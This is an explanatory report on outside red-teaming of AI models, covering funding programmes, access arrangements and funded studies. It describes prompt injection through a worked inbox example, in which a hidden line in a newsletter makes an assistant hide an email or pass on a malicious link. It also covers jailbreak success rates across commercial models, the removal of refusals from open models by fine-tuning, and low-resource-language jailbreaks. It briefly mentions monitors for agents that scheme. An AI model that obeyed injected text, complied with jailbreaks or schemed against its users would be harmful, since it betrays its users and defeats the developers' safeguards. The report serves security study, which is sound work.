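# Outside red-teaming of AI systems: research grants, public challenges and the evidence they produce

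## What outside red-teaming is and why developers invite it

Red-teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system misbehave to learn where it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy, and computer security borrowed it long before AI developers did. Large developers have their own red teams. Microsoft's, formed in 2018, ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Outside red-teaming is done by people who are not employed by the system's developer, such as academics with a grant, contestants after a prize, firms under contract, or users acting on their own initiative.

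A benchmark, the other common way of testing a model, is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so it measures only harms that its writers had in mind. Red-teamers look for harms that nobody has listed yet. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that as models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team had to work out for itself how a scammer might use one. Because red-teamers choose their own questions, two teams that examine the same model seldom ask the same ones, which makes their counts of failures hard to compare.

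### Jailbreaks, injections and judges

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to comply anyway. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, so it is more serious than a jailbreak that unlocks a single answer. Neither kind necessarily requires much mathematics. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that jailbreaks written by hand circulated far more widely on online forums than the machine-optimised strings that had drawn so much attention from AI safety researchers. An outsider with an ordinary account and some ingenuity can therefore find important weaknesses.

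Prompt injection exploits a different weakness by supplying instructions that compete with the ones the system should follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types these instructions into the conversation. For example, a visitor might persuade a shop's customer-service bot to write poetry instead of doing its job. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to take actions such as sending messages, browsing the web or editing code. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the agent's user, who may never see the hostile text.

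Suppose an assistant reads a person's inbox each morning and lists the messages that need an answer. A stranger sends a newsletter containing a line, invisible to the recipient, that tells the assistant to mark an urgent message from the landlord as read. If the assistant obeys, the landlord's message drops off the list. The attack requires no stolen password or server break-in, because the assistant receives its owner's request and the newsletter together as text, and language models often struggle to tell instructions from data. Bullwinkel and colleagues give this explanation for a more harmful version of the case, in which the hidden line makes the assistant pass on a malicious link.

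Whether such a test is informative depends on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Here the attacker knows an email address, controls the text of one message and wants another message to go unnoticed. A tester who could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions would be simulating a much stronger and perhaps much rarer attacker. Microsoft's scheme also allows for cases with no attacker, because ordinary users can encounter failures by accident.

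The threat model also has to cover the whole product. The same language model can help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a failure that is trivial for the novelist could injure a patient. With agents, the surrounding software, called the harness, matters as much. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October 2026 that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the harness adds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

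Finally, a person, a program or another AI model has to judge whether the attack succeeded. In the inbox example, a few lines of code are enough to check whether the landlord's message is marked as read. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because a model may answer a forbidden question vaguely or incorrectly, or give half of an answer that anyone could find in a library. Careful judges can disagree over whether such answers count, and a judge who requires more before counting a success will make the same model look safer.

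### Four arrangements

Outsiders test AI systems under four kinds of arrangement, which differ in who chooses the question, who grants access and who decides what the public learns.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted assessment | Developer and assessor agree on a scope | The developer, sometimes to unreleased models and internal records | The assessor writes; the developer reviews and may remove confidential material |
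| Funded independent research | The researchers | Nobody, for public products; the developer, for anything more | The researchers, unless they accepted conditions in return for access |
| Open challenge | The organiser | The organiser, to anyone who meets the entry rules | Mostly the organiser, through the contest rules |
| Unsolicited testing | The user | Nobody beyond the product's ordinary terms of use | The user, who also carries any legal risk |

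In the autumn of 2026, developers began to bring contracted assessors inside the company. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Red-teaming is only part of this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists it among the tasks of Accenture, a consultancy.

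In funded independent research, a foundation, government or developer pays researchers to pursue a question of their own. The form with the fewest conditions is the unrestricted gift, which requires no deliverables and gives the funder no control over the results. Microsoft supports university labs this way through its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). A challenge is a time-limited public contest, usually with prizes, to find failures in a named system or set of systems. The organiser chooses the target and defines what counts as a win, while participants choose their methods. In unsolicited testing, users try things on released products without an organiser and post what they find. Many keep no record of what did not work.

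These types of arrangement overlap. When an academic gets early access to an unreleased model on condition that the developer sees the paper first, the arrangement is somewhat like a contract, even if it is called a grant. The last column of the table is usually the most useful for readers assessing the results.

### The case for outsiders

Microsoft argues in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that finding many of the gravest failures takes specialist expertise, command of several languages or an understanding of a region, and that no single internal team can supply all of these. The argument is plausible, since a popular chatbot converses in far more languages than the members of any one security team speak. But Microsoft makes it while announcing its own programme and gives no count of failures that outsiders caught and its staff had missed, so that evidence has to come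 from the studies and contests themselves.

Specialists can judge what would help a wrongdoer. In 2025, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and to score how useful the guidance would be to a novice and to an expert like themselves (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, a term it uses for stress-testing particular safeguards. The experts worked with a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful, which only the developer could have provided.

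Having many testers helps because an attacker needs only one approach that works. Colleagues on a small team share habits and reading, and tend to miss the same things. Software can help them test more, and Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT for this once it had too many products to test by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider human judgement and creativity essential, and a crowd of strangers brings more variety of both than a program that reworks attacks its programmers already knew.

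Independence is harder to obtain. A developer that tests its own product has reasons to stop looking early, and OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". Assessors' payment never depended on the result, but the contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required them to get its written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as its confidential information.

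The embedded arrangements of late 2026 give assessors more freedom, within limits. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories and decides what falls into them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can state publicly that restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further constraint on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees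 tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics seem to be right about the level of access, because Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

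Giving an outside assessor generous access does not let the public check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, states its main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, conceded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. A contestant or grant-holder who attacks a public product sees far less of the system than METR did, but if the rules let them publish the whole record, other people can repeat the test. This is a large part of what grants and contests add to assessment under contract.

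### The main worries

Anyone can reuse a published attack until the developer blocks it. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce therefore warns developers of serious flaws before telling the public when a warning is likely to reduce harm, but keeps the freedom to publish. It treats only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, the way security vulnerabilities are usually treated, and holds that most bad model behaviour should be discussed openly. This distinction is sensible but not always easy to apply, since a group may not know how broadly a jailbreak works until it has tested it on many questions.

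The people who take part may also be a poor guide to real attackers. Contestants are self-selected people who like puzzles, have time to spare and obey the rules. A criminal with one profitable trick does not enter, nor does a state agency that can work on an attack for a year. A contest may overstate the threat if its prize attracts more skill than the system would ever face in use, or understate it if a deadline or a ban on certain methods excludes attacks that the system will face. Academic attackers have biases too. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues on phishing pages that had got past an AI filter. The people who made those pages relied on simple tricks, while most research at the time concerned elaborate ones.

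Publicity is another reason developers invite outside red-teaming. A developer that runs a contest picks the system, the date and the definition of a win, and can advertise the outcome if nobody wins. Participants are tempted to publicize failures instead. A shocking screenshot gets more attention than a dull but dangerous flaw in how an agent handles email, so attention is a bad measure of severity.

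### Proof that a failure exists, and how often it occurs

A red-teaming result can support two different claims. The first is that the system can fail in a particular way, and a single example can prove it. If the assistant marks the landlord's message as read even once because of an instruction in a newsletter, and a second tester can reproduce this, the claim is proven, regardless of how many newsletters failed first or whether the tester resembles a criminal. The proof requires a reliable judge of whether the attack succeeded and a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat it.

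The other claim is an estimate of how often failures occur, and it needs much more evidence. An attack success rate is the share of attempts (single tries at an attack), or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. Readers need the denominator to interpret it, since twelve successes in twenty attempts is a far higher rate than twelve in twenty thousand. Contests often obscure the denominator because participants choose which attempts to send in for judging, and these submissions are mostly the ones they think worked. Even a complete log of attempts wouldn't show how often ordinary users encounter failures, because it describes people who were trying to cause them.

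Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety for a related reason. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to attack the assistant with hidden lines, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The test therefore makes rates much above 1% unlikely but does not rule out lower ones, and at 1%, someone who sent 10,000 emails with hidden lines could expect about 100 successes. The calculation also covers only lines like those the testers wrote. A line in another language, or from a more skilled author, might work every time.

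A repair also affects the two claims differently. When a developer blocks the wording that fooled the assistant, the original attack stops working and the tester's proof no longer applies to the current version. To find out whether hidden instructions now succeed less often, testers need a fresh set of attacks, preferably from people who know what the repair was.

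## How grants, gifts and access programmes pay for outside testing

Writing new attacks, running them many times and checking the answers takes skilled labour and computing. Testers of a commercial model usually also pay the developer for each request sent through its API (application programming interface), which lets outside software query the model. If one attempt to attack an agent costs $2, including the judge's work, a $1,000 budget buys 500 attempts. If all 500 fail, a true success rate much above 0.6% is unlikely, by the calculation used for the inbox example. Lowering that figure to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures, and cost $60,000. The size of a grant therefore limits what researchers can claim, even if the grant comes with no conditions.

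### Microsoft's gifts

Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. One of its two parts is a set of unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. NYU's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for its existing work on the longer-term effects of deploying highly capable AI systems (NYU, 2026). If the other gifts were the same size, Microsoft gave $450,000 in all. These are modest sums for the field. Anthropic offers the fellows in its research programme about $15,000 a month for computing, and at that rate the NYU gift would last less than two months.

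Microsoft says it left the gifts unrestricted to avoid steering the research towards product requirements, and that it hopes for longer-term collaboration between universities and its security teams. Some of the labs study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, while others work on using AI to help defenders, so only part of the money pays for red-teaming.

A donor can award an unrestricted gift through a competition that it judges. In an earlier call for university research, Microsoft asked applicants for a proposal of up to seven pages and a budget, then gave the winners money to spend as they liked. Microsoft has announced the EXTRA recipients without explaining how it chose them.

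The other part of EXTRA is a network of specialists in particular languages, regions or kinds of attack, who take part directly in Microsoft's red-teaming. This is closer to contracted assessment, because Microsoft needs the specialists to fill gaps in its own testing, whereas a lab that receives a gift can study any company's models.

### The developers' pooled fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Late that year, they and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was above $450,000, about 18 times the NYU gift.

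The fund called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation, and synthetic content. Several of the winning projects involve red-teaming or something close to it. Faculty AI, a British company, is automating red-teaming for biological risks, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, meaning they covertly pursue aims their users did not give them. Other grants have little to do with attacking models, such as one to the California Institute of Technology for software that detects disguised biological threats.

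The fund has become less independent of the companies since it began. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described it as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". The Meridian Institute, which was in charge, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The call for proposals closed in January 2025, under Meridian, but the grants were announced 11 months later, under the Forum. The Forum called the review rigorous but did not name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

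### Governments and foundations

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models itself, opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. According to its *Grants* page, universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks revising the full proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute's staff before the funding decision. This should produce better proposals, but it also lets the funder shape the research question.

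The institute pays monthly in arrears, and only after the researchers report on agreed milestones. They also attend regular progress meetings and report against performance measures, some of them financial. A large university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but a small nonprofit may struggle, and the institute will consider a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. These terms protect taxpayers but suit work with predictable steps better than an open-ended search for failures.

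Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offers much larger grants. Its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. The first round supported 27 projects with $10 million, or about $370,000 each, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Successful applicants can also get computing, credits for developers' APIs and help from software engineers. Staff and outside reviewers choose the projects. Schmidt Sciences says failed proposals often include benchmarks and evaluations without a credible argument that they are valid, for instance that the scores will predict anything or will hold up once developers optimise for them. An applicant who proposed only to measure an attack success rate would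 presumably struggle.

Schmidt Sciences prefers to pay through gifts, but these carry more obligations than Microsoft's. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that a gift needs only a simple letter, while a grant requires a signed agreement with clauses on matters such as intellectual property. In either case, longer projects are funded one year at a time, and each further year depends on how much progress the team's annual report shows towards the goals in its proposal. Companies may join a project but cannot lead one, and research that aims to advocate particular legislation is ineligible.

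FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also does its own safety research, gives grants only to people nominated by established experts. It says on its *Grantmaking* page that this is because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications, and it promises public calls later. The money comes from a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Three of the four grants on the page concern attacks or defences. Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building agents that generate hostile inputs automatically, Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is trying to make safety training harder to undo, and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is examining prompt injection and attacks that corrupt a model's training data or steal the model. Nomination is quick and probably selects capable people, but it favours those the experts already know. This reduces the variety among outside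 testers, which is one of the main reasons for using them.

The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have designed a forum called AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. DARPA's *AI Forge* page lists the forum's subjects as interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). NSF announced a launch in summer 2026. By late August the first call had closed, according to the *AI Forge* page of GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's online platform, but the forum did not appear to have made any awards. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page then listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

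AI Forge has narrower rules than the British fund. Only US universities and military academies can apply, each with one proposal per round, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. The first round capped each budget at $1.5 million, plus cloud computing. Projects last 12 months, and winners must normally release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

### Credits, early access and fellowships

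OpenAI and Anthropic also subsidise research on their own models. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work on any publicly available model. It reviews applications four times a year and lists red-teaming among the subjects it wants to support. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. Anthropic's standard award, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, is also $1,000, for work on safety and alignment. Anthropic reviews applications monthly and sometimes receives thousands in a week.

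Neither company exempts the recipients from its usage policy, although most of a red-teamer's work involves asking for things the policy forbids. OpenAI tells researchers who lose access to appeal if they think it made a mistake. Anthropic calls jailbreaking research crucial to safety, but warns that it will act against any account whose rate of violations passes a threshold. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and those who specialise in jailbreaks can apply to the company's bug bounty, which pays for reports of weaknesses. A newcomer with an unfamiliar idea and no contact at the company can buy credits but risks losing the account halfway through a study.

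Recipients of credits often have more freedom to publish than assessors under contract. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, including work on weaknesses, and asks researchers to report security problems to the company immediately. The policy does not require approval for a paper, but OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors did in 2025.

Credits cover only released models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted participants to safety research, barred them from training other models on the outputs, and let OpenAI read their prompts and end their access without notice. Participants did not have to give OpenAI feedback. Anthropic's credit programme excludes unreleased models, which the company reserves for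 a "very limited number" of testing partnerships.

Fellowships support people rather than projects. For the groups that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for fellows in the United States, along with money for computing and a mentor from its research staff. The fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, on projects that fit Anthropic's research priorities, and over 80% of those in earlier groups produced papers. OpenAI (2026) began a similar pilot in September, due to end in February 2027. It expects each fellow to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and does not give fellows access to its internal systems. Fellows at either company can therefore test roughly what any paying customer could, but with more money and expert advice.

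| Programme | Who may take part | Who selects | What they receive | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTRA gifts | University labs | Microsoft | $25,000 in NYU's case | Nothing |
| AI Safety Fund | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Reviewers for the fund, now under the Frontier Model Forum | Over $450,000 on average in 2025 | The proposed project |
| Challenge Fund | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | AI Security Institute | £50,000 to £200,000 | Milestone reports and progress meetings |
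| FAR.AI grants | Researchers whom experts nominate | FAR.AI | Money from a $12 million pool | The proposed project |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Universities, nonprofits and national laboratories worldwide | Staff and outside reviewers | Up to $5 million or more, plus computing and credits | Annual reports, which decide renewal |
| AI Forge | US universities and military academies | A governing council | Up to $1.5 million, plus cloud computing | A one-year project with open-source results |
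| API credits | Safety researchers | OpenAI or Anthropic | Usually up to $1,000 in credits | Compliance with the usage policy |
| Company fellowships | Individuals | OpenAI or Anthropic | Stipend, computing and a mentor | A paper or similar output |

### Whether the funder's interests affect the findings

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that the researchers they fund might test. A research group that hopes for a second gift has a reason to go easy on the donor, even if nobody asks it to. Such ties are common in computer science. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. This finding does not show whether the money changed anyone's results.

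Medicine has the best evidence that funding can affect a study's findings. The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable effectiveness results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Standard checks on the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Bias can therefore remain in studies that look well run, perhaps because sponsors choose what to compare a drug with or how to describe the outcome.

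Funding probably biases red-teaming less than it biases drug trials. A drug company wants a positive result, and the scientist hoping to publish usually wants one too. An academic red-teamer makes a name by breaking a well-known model, so the career incentive works against the interests of a donor whose model is the target. Other people can repeat an attack on a public model in an afternoon if the researchers release enough detail, whereas repeating a clinical trial takes years. But failed attacks attract less scrutiny than successful ones. If a funded team reports that a model withstood its attacks, outsiders can't easily tell whether the team tried hard enough.

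An unrestricted gift stops the donor from vetoing a paper or demanding a particular product test, but the donor still chooses who gets the money and whether to give again. A company could change which questions the field investigates by supporting only researchers whose interests suit it, even if it never interfered with their work. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018), a review of research on this effect, found that companies tended to favour research on products and activities they could sell. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft chose its 18 labs this way, but without published selection criteria outsiders cannot rule it out.

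OpenAI more clearly limits the questions its security grants will fund. The *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* page gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results and says that OpenAI will not currently consider "offensive-security projects". Research on breaking into computer systems can help criminals, which is a respectable reason for the exclusion. But researchers who want to develop attacks must look for money elsewhere, and if every developer adopted the same rule, defences would get more study than the attacks they have to withstand.

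Pooled funding gives each company less power over grantees. Anthropic cannot easily punish a grantee of the AI Safety Fund for embarrassing findings about Claude, because three competitors and several philanthropies also paid for the grant, and the competitors might not object to those findings. Pooling gives less protection when a finding threatens all four companies, for example by suggesting that no current safeguard works well enough to justify releasing a certain kind of model. The obvious protection against that was an independent administrator, which the fund lost in 2025. The list of grantees is still mildly reassuring, since a fund trying to avoid bad news would be unlikely to pay for automated red-teaming or for studies of how far agents can carry out cyberattacks.

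Some philanthropic funders also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the fund's backers, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, used to run Google. Apollo Research received its grant from a fund that OpenAI had helped to finance, and less than a year later became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. These ties are not evidence of bias, but readers of Apollo's findings should know about them.

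No study comparable to the medical reviews seems to exist for AI red-teaming. Such a study would need many tests of the same models by teams with different funders, judged by the same standard, but researchers rarely attack the same version of a model in the same way. For now, the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that gifts and pooled funds reduce a company's control over individual results but leave largely intact its influence over which researchers and subjects get support. Money from governments and from foundations without stakes in AI companies would reduce that influence further, though these funders have their own priorities, such as AI Forge's focus on national security.

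Outside researchers would still depend on AI companies for access even if their funding came from elsewhere. A team with a government grant needs an OpenAI account to test OpenAI's models, and the company can suspend that account under its usage policy. Researchers can avoid this by studying open-weight models, which they download and run on their own computers, but then they cannot test the safeguards that OpenAI or Anthropic places around a commercial product.

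## What funded academic studies have found

Grants for AI red-teaming often can't be traced all the way to published results, even though academic papers usually name their funders. FAR.AI was one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum lists its project as "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models". *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, covers almost exactly this subject. But it names no funder, and it came out in July 2025, five months before the Forum announced the award. The grant may have paid for this study, for later work, or for both.

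### Open models with their safeguards removed

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so the refusals its developer trained into it may not last. Dombrowski and colleagues studied how much more help with dangerous tasks such a model gives once its refusals are removed. They tested two model families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They compared each original model with its altered copies.

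The team measured knowledge and willingness separately. To measure knowledge, it gave the models a published multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions, harmless in themselves, on biology, chemistry and computer security. To measure willingness, it asked them 1,111 openly harmful questions and used an AI judge to determine how often they complied. It then multiplied the two scores to get a rough measure of the dangerous help a model would provide. The "safety gap" is the difference between the altered model's combined score and the original's.

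In biology, the largest Llama model scored 85% on knowledge but complied with only 3% of the harmful questions, so the product of the two scores was about 0.03. After brief retraining on harmful examples, it complied with 80% and still scored 85% on knowledge, which raised the product to 0.68. Refusal training had evidently suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. Retraining on harmless examples also raised compliance to 60% or more, so a business adapting a model for its customers could weaken the safeguards by accident.

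The paper's main finding is that the gap widens as models grow, but the pattern is not fully consistent. In its figures, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a slightly smaller biology gap than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because the unaltered larger model already complied with 18% of the harmful questions. The smallest unaltered Qwen model complied with 74%, so the gap widens in that family partly because the larger unaltered models refuse more often. The measure also assumes that a model does as well on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues concede may exaggerate the danger.

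Meta and Alibaba could not repair copies that people had already downloaded, so any improvement had to come in later models. In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported that open-weight models were still systematically vulnerable, though to a different kind of attack.

### The same attacks on four commercial models

A company that keeps its model's weights private can add filters and monitors that outsiders cannot remove. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), another FAR.AI study, compared these safeguards on four flagship models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,500 combinations of them on all four models. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The tests used harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological,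 radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

Testing every combination on all 72 requests in each area would have cost too much. The researchers first screened each combination on 8 requests per area and then on 24 others, and dropped it from an area if it worked on fewer than half. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that area, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

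| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes clear that the costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

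The random combinations provide a baseline for judging the expert's skill. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert also did best in the areas where random search had done best. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helps exploit the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than uncover new ones. This overlap may be partly due to the study's design, because the expert had to build from the same 67 techniques.

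The two zeros are better evidence than most failed attacks because the same combinations worked on other models, so the attackers weren't simply inept. But by the calculation used for the inbox example, a success rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible after 1,000 failed random attempts, and the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently get past the safeguards on frontier models, although developers have made this much harder.

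The judge, a set of three automated evaluators, probably made all four models look safer than they were. When the researchers checked it against people's labels on 600 answers, it wrongly reported success for 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed successes at that rate for every combination, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark, so one that worked on 85% of requests to Claude or GPT might not have been counted. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, though newer work cited in the study suggests that this effect disappears in more capable models.

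FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted copy before publication. It also tested an older Grok model, which allows one comparison over time. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. Grok 4.5 was already available when the report came out, so the report can't have caused the improvement.

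The acknowledgements list no grant, though they credit Nemesys Insights, another AI Safety Fund grantee, with helping to validate the questions. The fund is also one of FAR.AI's principal supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The results did not favour all of the fund's backers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped to finance it, did best in the comparison, and the maker of Grok, which did not, came last, but Google also helped to finance it and its model did badly. Developers can ask for the unredacted report and check the results themselves.

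### Testing explanations on Go programs

Researchers can explain a failure more fully when they can rebuild the system that fails. The clearest example is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), in which Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Their program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. It won by steering the game towards large rings of stones, which KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers learned to do the same without a computer and beat several other superhuman programs.

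KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence worked against newly trained attackers, and tried two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

The other defence tested Wu's explanation of why the attack worked. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. If so, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, should resist the attack. Nobody had built a professional-level Go program of that type, so the researchers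 trained one.

| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hand-picked positions to KataGo's training | None, against the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5%, against the original attacker | 78% |

In the last column, all three defenders still lost often, even though each examined about 65,000 possible continuations before every move and KataGo needs only 64 to play at a superhuman level. The transformer's losses rule out the convolutional design as the cause, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect the training method, in which a program learns only by playing itself and may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

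The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched briefly but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Another attacker overcame even very long searches, but training it took about a quarter as much computing as training the defender.

In February 2024 Wu, KataGo's developer, added positions from two of the new attackers to its training. The researchers then trained another attacker, and the 56% in the table is its result against the May 2024 version. Wu's repairs worked against the attacks he had seen, but each time a new variation on the same idea succeeded. Chatbots differ from Go programs in many ways, but the result is a good reason to test any repair with new attacks.

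According to the paper, FAR.AI paid three of the authors from its unrestricted funds. IVADO, a Canadian research consortium, and Quebec's public research fund supported the fourth, and a Lightspeed grant supported the fifth.

### Safety training in less common languages

In 2023, GPT-4 refused nearly every openly harmful request in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) tested whether it also refused such requests in languages with little text available for training. Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, four with scarce data, four with a moderate amount and four with plenty. They used the English originals as the control, and people labelled the replies.

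Fewer than 1% of the English requests succeeded, compared with 16% to 53% in the individual scarce-data languages. The paper's headline figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four scarce-data languages, which gives the attacker four tries instead of one. It is therefore fairer to compare the English rate with 53%, the highest rate for a single language. But the extra tries can't explain the whole effect, because the success rate was only 11% when the attacker had four tries in languages with plentiful data.

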